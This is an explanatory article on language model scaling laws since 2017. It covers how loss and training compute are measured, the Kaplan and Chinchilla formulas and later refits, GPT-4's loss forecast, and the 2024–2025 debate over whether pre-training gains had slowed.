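# Language model scaling since 2017: which predicted limits were passed and which remain

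## What a scaling law says, and what counts as a limit

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large ones. Scaling a language model means trying to improve it by making it larger, training it on more text and using more computation for the training. Since 2017 researchers have described the effect of scale with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to these quantities. Over the same period critics, forecasters and some of the people who fitted the formulas have predicted points, popularly called walls, at which the improvement would stop. To judge whether a predicted wall existed, readers need to know what the formulas cover, which is less than the word "law" suggests, and what the forecaster meant by a wall.

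### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words or parts of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

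Scaling laws score a model by its loss, which is the average, over every token in a test text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". A probability of one in four gives 1.39, one in two gives 0.69 and certainty gives 0, so lower is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, which is what a model would score if every next token were a toss-up between two candidates.

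Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text, cut into tokens in the same way. Suppose one tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) splits "chocolate" into two pieces, and the model gives each piece a probability of one half. The average loss per token is 0.69. A second tokenizer keeps the word whole, and another model gives it a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39. The two models predict the word equally well, since both give it a total probability of one quarter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in response to proposals to compare developers by their losses.

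Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it produces the base model. All later training is post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Raschka summarizes pre-training as giving the model knowledge and post-training as giving it access to that knowledge. OpenAI makes much the same distinction in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post.

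Running a trained model also takes computation, called inference compute, and a model can use a great deal of it by writing out long reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's post, such reasoning drastically increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. A flat loss curve would therefore not prove that AI systems had stopped improving. Scaling laws in the original sense concern only pre-training.

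### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show where the six comes from. To produce a forecast, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another four.

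The rule agrees well with published cases. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a report by the trade publication PPC Land, repeats a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training compute is given as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the same figure. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation that grow with the length of text the model reads at once. For models that use only part of the network for each token, N should count only the active parameters.

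The rule also means that, for a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens. The compute-optimal split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute.

### The formula

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, wrote the law in a form general enough to cover most later versions:

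L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here L is the loss and x is whichever resource is in short supply: parameters, data or compute. The constant x₀ sets the scale and has no deeper meaning. The larger the exponent α, the faster the loss falls as x grows. The second term is the reducible loss, which more scale can remove. L∞ is the irreducible loss, or floor.

Loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. On a file of fair coin tosses, no model, however large, can get below a loss of 0.69, because the correct probability for each toss is one half. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, but even a reader who knew everything about English would not know every next word. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the expected loss of any model exactly equals the entropy of the text (its inherent unpredictability) plus a term for the distance between the model's probabilities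 and the true ones, which is zero only when the two agree.

The power law, by contrast, is only a curve that fits the measurements. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes why loss falls this way as unclear. The floor in a fitted formula may not be the true one either. Henighan and colleagues could equate the two only by assuming that an infinitely large transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with unlimited data would model the text perfectly. If that assumption is wrong, another design might reach a lower loss. In its post, OpenAI says it does not know the entropy of its own test data.

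When size and data both vary, the formula needs a term for each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the floor. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their training runs. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the N term shrinks toward zero and the loss levels off at E + B / D^β, which is above the floor but can't be lowered by a bigger model.

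### Why diminishing returns are not a wall

With an exponent of 0.05 for compute, close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by 0.71. The last column of the table below applies this to an invented model with a loss of 2.00 and a floor of 1.50.

| Training compute | Reducible loss remaining | Total loss in the example |
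|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 2.00 |
| 10× | 89% | 1.95 |
| 1,000× | 71% | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | 1.75 |

These are poor returns by most standards. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows this by rewriting the law in terms of the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, an exponent of 0.05 means that the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. Ord's calculation treats the whole loss as reducible, as the formula of Kaplan and colleagues did. If the loss has a floor, the calculation applies only to the part above it, and halving the total loss takes even more compute or is impossible.

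Kaplan and colleagues state that power laws imply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in compute, from the first to the sixth, removes 11% of the remaining reducible loss. A wall would be a departure from that pattern, such as a tenfold increase that removed only 3%, or nothing. The fact that progress now takes far more compute than it used to is what the law predicts, so it is not a reason to think the law is failing.

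The small late gains may matter more than they appear to. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a string of random tokens to every text the model sees. The loss rises by a constant amount, so every improvement is a smaller percentage of the total, even though the model has learned exactly as much as before. The distance from the floor would be a better measure, and a small reduction in it might be a large gain in quality. In its post, OpenAI goes further and expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. This conjecture is hard to check while nobody knows where the floor is.

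### Four kinds of predicted limit

People who predict a wall have meant at least four things by it, and different evidence would settle each.

Some predict that the curve itself bends, so that beyond a certain scale extra compute lowers the loss by less than the fitted exponent implies. Testing this requires training larger base models by the same methods, with enough data, and comparing their losses with the values the earlier fit gives. The prediction is right if successive runs have losses above those values and the gap widens, and wrong if a run past the stated scale falls on or below the curve. Total loss flattens near the floor even when the law holds, so a gentle flattening is compatible with both views, and bad tuning can raise a run's loss regardless of scale. Graphs of loss by release date are weak evidence here because developers change their methods between models. Raschka, commenting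 on such a graph, asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Another possible limit is a shortage, where the formula is right but developers lack the text, chips or electricity to follow it further. A predicted shortage would be confirmed if developers used up what was available, wanted more and could not get it, and larger models levelled off as a result. It would be refuted if a training run used more of the input than the forecaster thought existed. A sceptical 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology objects to the idea of running out of data, because developers can always get more at a rising cost. This is a fair objection for text, and it means that many predicted shortages are predictions about price. A shortage of finished data centres is more literal, since even a rich company has to wait for construction.

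A third prediction is that the loss will keep falling but that this will not bring new abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would carry over to downstream tasks, the things people want a model to do. AI as Normal Technology argues that scaling laws describe only perplexity and that no comparable regularity governs the appearance of new skills. OpenAI's post agrees in part, saying that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss. Confirming the prediction would require a series of base models whose loss falls while their score on a named task stays flat. The test would have to leave room for higher scores, and testers would have to put equal effort into drawing the skill out of each model. A larger model that was trained the same way and could do the task would refute the prediction.

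The last kind of limit is economic, where the next step is possible and would work but costs more than it is worth. AI as Normal Technology compares language models with processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers judged further increases too costly and mostly pointless. The essay notes that nothing in the earlier trend showed that it would stop. Ord's answer is that a model's value may grow much faster than its accuracy score, in which case a developer can rationally pay for very poor technical returns. The evidence for an economic limit is how companies behave. The limit is real if companies with the money and chips decline to build the larger model, or build it and cannot earn back the cost, but not if they build it and profit.

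An economic limit can also appear when developers discover cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, distinguishes this from a physical constraint, having too few chips for a very large training run. In either case, the developer appears from outside to have stopped making its models bigger.

### Five verdicts

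A predicted limit can fare in five ways.

| Verdict | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Passed | Developers scaled the same method beyond the stated point and the improvement continued. |
| Got round | The obstacle remained, but another method delivered the improvement it was supposed to prevent. |
| Postponed | Forecasters moved the expected date later, and the new date has not arrived. |
| Standing | The limit holds developers back now. |
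| Untested | Nobody has reached the scale at which the limit should appear. |

Whether a limit was passed or got round depends on what the forecaster claimed. Suppose a forecaster claimed that larger base models would never solve a certain class of puzzle. If a larger base model solves it, scaling has passed the limit. If a model of the old size solves it after reinforcement learning, developers have got round the limit, and the claim about base models may still be true.

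Each of the five applies only if the prediction names a point. Kaplan and colleagues named one when they calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, and said that their laws must break down there or earlier. They allowed for an error of a factor of ten either way, but a large enough model can still test the prediction. AI as Normal Technology said that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over, and few outcomes could contradict that. The bare statement that improvement in loss must end somewhere is even harder to contradict, because it follows from the existence of a floor. The people who fitted the first curves for large language models also said this.

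## The measured curves from 2017 to 2023, and their corrections

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu published the first broad set of scaling curves, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They wanted to know how much more training data improves accuracy, and whether a developer could predict the gain before paying for the data. They measured the gain in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about fifty years of computing time on graphics processors.

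### One shape in four fields

For each field, the team took a leading model design and a large training set, shuffled the set and cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. The largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For every portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error, scoring all the models on the same held-out data. On logarithmic axes, the results lay close to straight lines, as a power law would. The slopes of the lines varied widely.

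| Task | Error measured | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | loss | 0.066 | 36,000× |
| Predicting characters | loss | 0.094 | 1,600× |
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220× |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10× |
| Image classification | loss | 0.350 | 7× |

The last column is calculated from the exponents, assuming that the lines continue that far and the floor is zero. Language improved by far the most slowly. Based on earlier theory, researchers had expected an exponent of 0.5, at which halving the error takes four times as much data, or 1, at which it takes twice as much. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured exponents were smaller.

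None of the changes tested made the lines steeper. Two quite different designs of word model gave nearly the same slope. Changing the training algorithm for the character models lowered the whole line by about 5% without changing its slope. In these tests, a better design improved results by a fixed percentage at every scale.

They divided the full learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, as image classifiers did when trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category. The power law begins once there is enough data to learn from. Finally, the curve flattens as the model nears the irreducible error. The team reached this last region only in toy problems. Hardware limited them in 2017, since their largest models ran out of memory and their longest training runs took six weeks.

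The team also encountered two false limits on scaling. The first appeared when the word models reached 10% of the full data set and their losses began to rise above the line. The team took this as a sign of poor training settings, adjusted the batch size and learning rate, and closed much of the gap. The second appeared when model size was fixed, because a small model stopped improving with less data than a larger one. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million parameters improved until around 860 hours.

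### Parameters, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, treated parameters, data and compute as separate resources and studied what happens when each is limited. They trained transformers on 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

| Scarce resource | Exponent | Range covered | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 5% |
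| Training tokens | 0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | 6% |
| Training compute | 0.050 | eight orders of magnitude | 3% |

The researchers left a floor term out of their fits because they saw no sign that their models were approaching the floor. They also didn't count the parameters in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers the network can process, because the curves were cleaner without them.

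At a fixed number of parameters, a transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. Even a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss only slightly. The type of network mattered more than it had in Baidu's experiments. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

The most influential result was that the optimal number of parameters grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the optimal number of tokens as only the 0.27 power. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on about 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues listed GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG at 530 billion. The number of training tokens barely changed, at 300 billion for the first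 two and 270 billion for the largest.

### A limit hidden in the formulas

The slow growth in data is behind the contradiction near a trillion parameters that Kaplan and colleagues found in their own formulas. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On their advice, a developer with C of these units trains on about

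D ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 tokens.

Their data formula gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with D tokens, (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095. Putting the first expression into this formula gives a lower bound on loss that falls roughly as C^−0.025. The compute formula has the loss falling as C^−0.050, twice as fast, so above some amount of compute it predicts a loss below that bound. The table uses the rounded constants printed in the paper.

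| Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²² | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 10,000,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.19 | 1.33 |

The paper puts the crossing at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7. Using the rounded constants puts it nearer 10⁵ petaflop/s-days. The difference is within the tenfold margin of error the researchers allowed, and it shows how far rounding an exponent moves the crossing of two shallow lines.

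"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conjectures that, by the point where its formulas had to fail, a transformer might have extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss at that point, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the lowest achievable loss. This conjecture predicts a limit and gives its approximate location.

The estimated point is 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with a margin from 8.6 × 10²² to 8.6 × 10²⁴. When the paper appeared, this was several orders of magnitude more compute than its authors had used to train any model. Multiplying parameters by tokens and by six gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 8.6 × 10²³ for Megatron-Turing NLG, which almost exactly matched the central estimate by early 2022. Megatron-Turing NLG followed the older practice of training many parameters on relatively little text.

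### Chinchilla

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported that the earlier recipe was wrong. They had trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated in three ways how best to split compute between parameters and tokens.

In one method, the researchers trained each model size for four lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. Too small a model lacks capacity and too large a model sees too little text, so loss is lowest at a size in between, which they estimated by fitting a parabola. In the last method, they fitted their formula for size and data, given in the previous section, to all the final losses together.

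| Method | Optimal size grows as compute to the power | Optimal data grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| One formula for all runs | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

So parameters and tokens should grow roughly in step. The team tested this with the amount of compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. They estimated that the best model for that much compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. It also correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

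The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher covered only two large runs, with none in between, and two other factors may have favored Chinchilla. It used a better training algorithm, and because it was trained on four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. A smaller experiment avoided most of these problems. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, the team trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, and one of 4.7 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

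Chinchilla's split removes the contradiction. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, the lower bound from the data formula falls as C^−0.0475, nearly as fast as the compute formula's C^−0.050, so the two lines cross at a compute some thirty orders of magnitude higher. Within the Chinchilla formula the problem cannot arise, because one equation gives the loss for every pairing of model size and data. A trillion-parameter model is also no longer optimal near the old limit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it would be optimal only at 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 150 times the compute at that limit, with 21 trillion tokens of text.

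Developers got round this limit and improved their models by changing the recipe. A model that follows the old recipe does run short of data as it grows, and the shortage was already hurting Gopher's performance. The conjecture that models would have nothing left to learn from text also held up poorly. Chinchilla used two-thirds of the compute at the predicted point and more than the predicted 10¹² tokens, but according to the formula its developers fitted, a good part of its loss could still be removed.

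### The formula with numbers in it

The constants in the published paper give

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Chinchilla has 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 × 10¹² tokens (D). Its finite size adds 0.083 to the loss floor of 1.69, and its finite data adds 0.163, giving a loss of about 1.94.

If ten times the compute is divided evenly between model size and data, each grows by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty falls to 0.056 and the data penalty to 0.118, which brings the loss to about 1.86. The total loss falls by less than 4%, although its reducible part, the sum of the two penalties, falls by 29%.

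If the whole increase in compute goes into data instead, Chinchilla's published formula predicts a loss of 1.859 for a model of the old size trained on 14 trillion tokens, slightly better than the 1.865 for the even split. According to the same formula, Chinchilla itself should have been smaller and trained on much more data.

### The refit

The oddity came from a mistake in the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the third method without access to the original data. Working at the research organisation Epoch AI, they took a graph from the paper, on which each training run is a coloured dot, and read the size and compute of each run from the dot's position and the loss from its colour. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five outliers, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the rest:

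L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The constants published in the Chinchilla paper fitted the reconstructed data badly. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the averages were so small that the program stopped too early. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed this error. Stopping early also explained the paper's surprisingly narrow range for the optimal size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

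| Constants | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute, split evenly | Ten times the compute, all in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.859 |
| Refitted | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.931 |

With the refitted constants, the formula favors increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, in agreement with the other two methods. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted one implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The practical advice did not change because the error affected only one of the three methods behind it.

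The change in the floor matters more for estimating where scaling ends. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, so Chinchilla's distance from it shrank from about 0.25 to 0.16. Correcting a program, with no change to any model, removed more than a third of the apparent room for improvement. The published constants predict a loss of 1.80 for the trillion-parameter model of the previous section, but under the refit no model of any size could get that low.

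### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if the schedule had been set to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that most of Kaplan's models were very small.

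*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the earlier team left the embedding table out of its parameter counts. The table holds about half the parameters in a 20-million-parameter model but a negligible share in a large one. When a model grows from 20 million parameters to 20 billion, the total increases a thousandfold, but the count without the table increases nearly two-thousandfold. Leaving the table out therefore makes the optimal model size appear to grow faster than it does, especially among small models.

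To find out how much of the disagreement came from leaving out the embedding table, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes the earlier team had used, then excluded the table from the parameter counts. They got an exponent for optimal size of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, compared with the earlier team's 0.73. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the table. Switching from the old style of learning-rate schedule to the new one raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite direction from what Hoffmann's team had suggested. The results from the trained models agree with the simulation, but the models were so small that the argument rests mostly on the simulation.

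The same analysis addresses another apparent conflict, between two teams' exponents for how loss falls with compute. One team reports 0.057 (0.050 after a correction for batch size), while the other's formula implies about 0.178. The larger number describes only the part of the loss above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all are around 0.05 when researchers fit a plain power law without a floor, including to Chinchilla's data. Using exponents to argue that scaling has sped up or slowed down therefore requires checking whether each fit included a floor.

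Later work has mostly supported Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the analysis and confirmed its guidance. However, the Chinchilla paper's appendix shows that straight lines fitted separately to the small, medium and large runs differed. This curvature, which the paper left out of its fit, suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget might be smaller than the formula predicts.

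### GPT-4: a prediction made in advance

Apart from the single test with Chinchilla, all the fits so far describe runs that had already finished. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after training began and without any results from that run. OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law plus a floor, the form that Henighan and colleagues had used, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

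The GPT-4 run is a better test of whether the curve bends than anything before it. The method stayed the same across the range, the test text was internal company code that was not in the training data, and the extrapolation covered a factor of 10,000 in compute. The curve did not bend within that range. But this is one run on one kind of text, code is more regular than prose, and OpenAI was reporting its own success. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training compute. Its graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run went past the limit that Kaplan's team had predicted.

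### Why a power law, and where it might end

A theory of the power law could in principle predict where it stops holding. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory and admitted that this made it difficult to know when to trust their laws. For their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues drew on a theory that suggested exponents of around one half for both model size and data, but they measured 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

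One family of explanations, which includes *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), is geometric. It treats every possible passage of text as a point on a surface with d dimensions, one for each independent way in which passages can vary. The training examples are scattered over this surface, and the model must predict what lies between them. Its predictions get worse as the distance to the nearest example grows. Halving the distance between neighbours takes four times as many points in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. The typical distance therefore falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the dataset size. If the error is a power of that distance, it follows a power law in D, with a small exponent when d is large. Kaplan and colleagues mention a very rough version of this idea, in which the exponent is one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. Their data exponent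 of 0.095 would imply about ten features.

On this account, the scaling law continues for as long as the surface has finer detail to fill in, with no natural stopping point before the floor. How much detail human text contains is an open question that can't be settled from the early part of the curve.

Another explanation treats predicting text as drawing on many separate pieces of knowledge, or skills, each either learned or not. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1 / k^(1+a). A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails on the rest. Adding up the frequencies of those remaining skills gives a loss proportional to 1 / n^a, which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a is the exponent α in the Chinchilla formula. Progress slows because the remaining skills are rarer, so learning each one reduces the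 loss by less.

In this version, improvement can end. If the list is finite, a large enough model learns every skill on it, and if rare skills are scarcer than the rule predicts, the curve drops away early. A skill that never appears in the training text stays unlearned at any model size. If a model must encounter a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the theory also predicts that the data exponent β equals α / (1 + α), or about 0.26. The published Chinchilla value of 0.28 is close to that, but the refitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so the correction removed apparent support for the simplest form of the theory.

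Neither account gives a number of FLOP at which improvement stops. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, observes that theories based on approximation explain the power law but not the flattening at the end. The flattening is the more relevant part for predicted limits.

### How far to trust an extrapolation

A curve can fit every measured point and still predict wrongly beyond them. GPT-4's graph is an example. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* refits it over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A plain power law gives an exponent of 0.067 and accounts for 96% of the variation, which many people would accept as a good fit. Adding a floor of 0.92 bits per word (bits are loss measured with base-2 logarithms) raises the exponent to 0.120 and the variation accounted for to 99.99%. Under the plain law, the loss can fall towards zero, very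 slowly. Under the law with a floor, about 320 times the compute halves the distance to 0.92, and the loss never falls below it.

Better formulas do not always make extrapolation much more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the Kaplan team's way of linking model size and data, and compares it with the original Chinchilla form. On one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla form accounts for 99.5% of the variation, but its error is about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new law nearly halves the error inside the range but reduces it only from 2.46 to 2.32 far outside. When the researchers fitted both laws to a more limited, L-shaped selection of the runs, the gap was much wider, with errors of 9.82 for the Chinchilla form and 1.57 for the new law. How well a law extrapolates therefore depends heavily on which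 small models researchers use to fit it.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls part of the difficulty the Rashomon effect, statisticians' term for when several models explain the same data about equally well. It cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas of Chinchilla's second method. A bias could arise because the valley in the Chinchilla formula is symmetrical only if α and β are equal. If they differ, one side is steeper than the other, and a parabola, which is always symmetrical, can put the lowest point in the wrong place. Small errors of this kind at each budget can tilt the line fitted through the estimated lowest points, and the resulting error grows as the line is extrapolated further.

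There is also little public data to check the curves against. The largest training runs for which the founding papers give both a measured loss and compute in FLOP are Gopher and Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP each. The fixed-budget runs behind Chinchilla's valley-shaped loss curves stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 200 times lower. GPT-4's curve may extend further, but its compute axis has no units, so nobody outside OpenAI can place it on the same scale as the others. The public had little data on later base models until OpenAI released a series of losses in November 2026.

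## Did pre-training stop paying off in 2024?

In November 2024, twenty months after the release of GPT-4, several news outlets cited anonymous employees in reporting that the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were falling short of the companies' expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of the reports by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the most detail about an OpenAI model code-named Orion. A quarter of the way through its training, Orion performed about as well as GPT-4. The finished model was better, but it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google had put more data and computing power into its next Gemini model, which improved more slowly than the company expected. Anthropic had fallen behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, and staff were disappointed with the model's performance given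 its size and cost.

The heads of two of these companies denied that anything had stopped. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that it could happen with any new model. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was now back in an age of discovery. People took his remark seriously because he had been one of the strongest advocates of scale.

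At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, Sutskever said that pre-training as researchers knew it would end because computing power kept growing while the supply of internet text did not. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform what models could do. Both a shortage of text and smaller practical gains from scale are compatible with loss continuing to fall along the same curve.

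### What the reports left out

None of the accounts of Orion reported its loss. The employees spoke of performance, which could mean that the loss was higher than the scaling curve predicted, that the loss matched the curve but the model's abilities improved less than expected, or that both improved about as much as the scaling law implied but the company had hoped for more.

By a rough calculation, the scaling law predicted only a modest gain from GPT-4 to Orion. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before. The fit to GPT-4's own curve, described in the previous section, has an exponent of 0.12 for the reducible loss, the part above the floor. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 42% of the reducible loss, while a tenfold increase, assumed here for Orion, removes 24%. From a quarter of the way through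 a training run to its end, compute grows fourfold, which removes 15%. A model exactly on the curve could therefore have matched GPT-4 early in training and then improved only modestly, as the employees described.

The reports were compatible with an unbroken scaling law, a possibility that most headlines saying the law had failed left out. This does not prove that Orion was on the curve, because the factor of ten is an assumption and the loss partway through a run also depends on the learning-rate schedule.

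### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was a very large model, but it wasn't trained to write out long reasoning as some of OpenAI's other models were by then, and many users thought it wasn't good enough to justify its size. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API within five months.

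GPT-4.5's failure as a product is weak evidence about its loss. Anthropic had put a great deal of post-training into its model's coding, so comparing the two models mixed the quality of the base models with that of everything done to them afterwards. The failure is some evidence that a lower loss alone will not earn back the cost of a larger model if a cheaper one does the job customers pay for.

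GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Every previous generation had used more compute than the one before, and continuing that trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. OpenAI published no figure of its own. Epoch's estimate matters for the argument about 2024 because scaling laws predict a flat loss if a company stops adding compute.

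You's explanation of why OpenAI stopped adding compute begins with its limited supply of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed them to answer users' questions and run experiments. He called such a choice "pretty irresponsible". Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years would also require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold every year, which he thought unrealistic.

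The other reason was that reinforcement learning for reasoning offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pre-training was not dead, and that labs would have reason to scale it up again once the returns to reasoning fell to the same level. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a better model by the summer of 2025, and reinforcement learning let it do so without waiting for new data centres.

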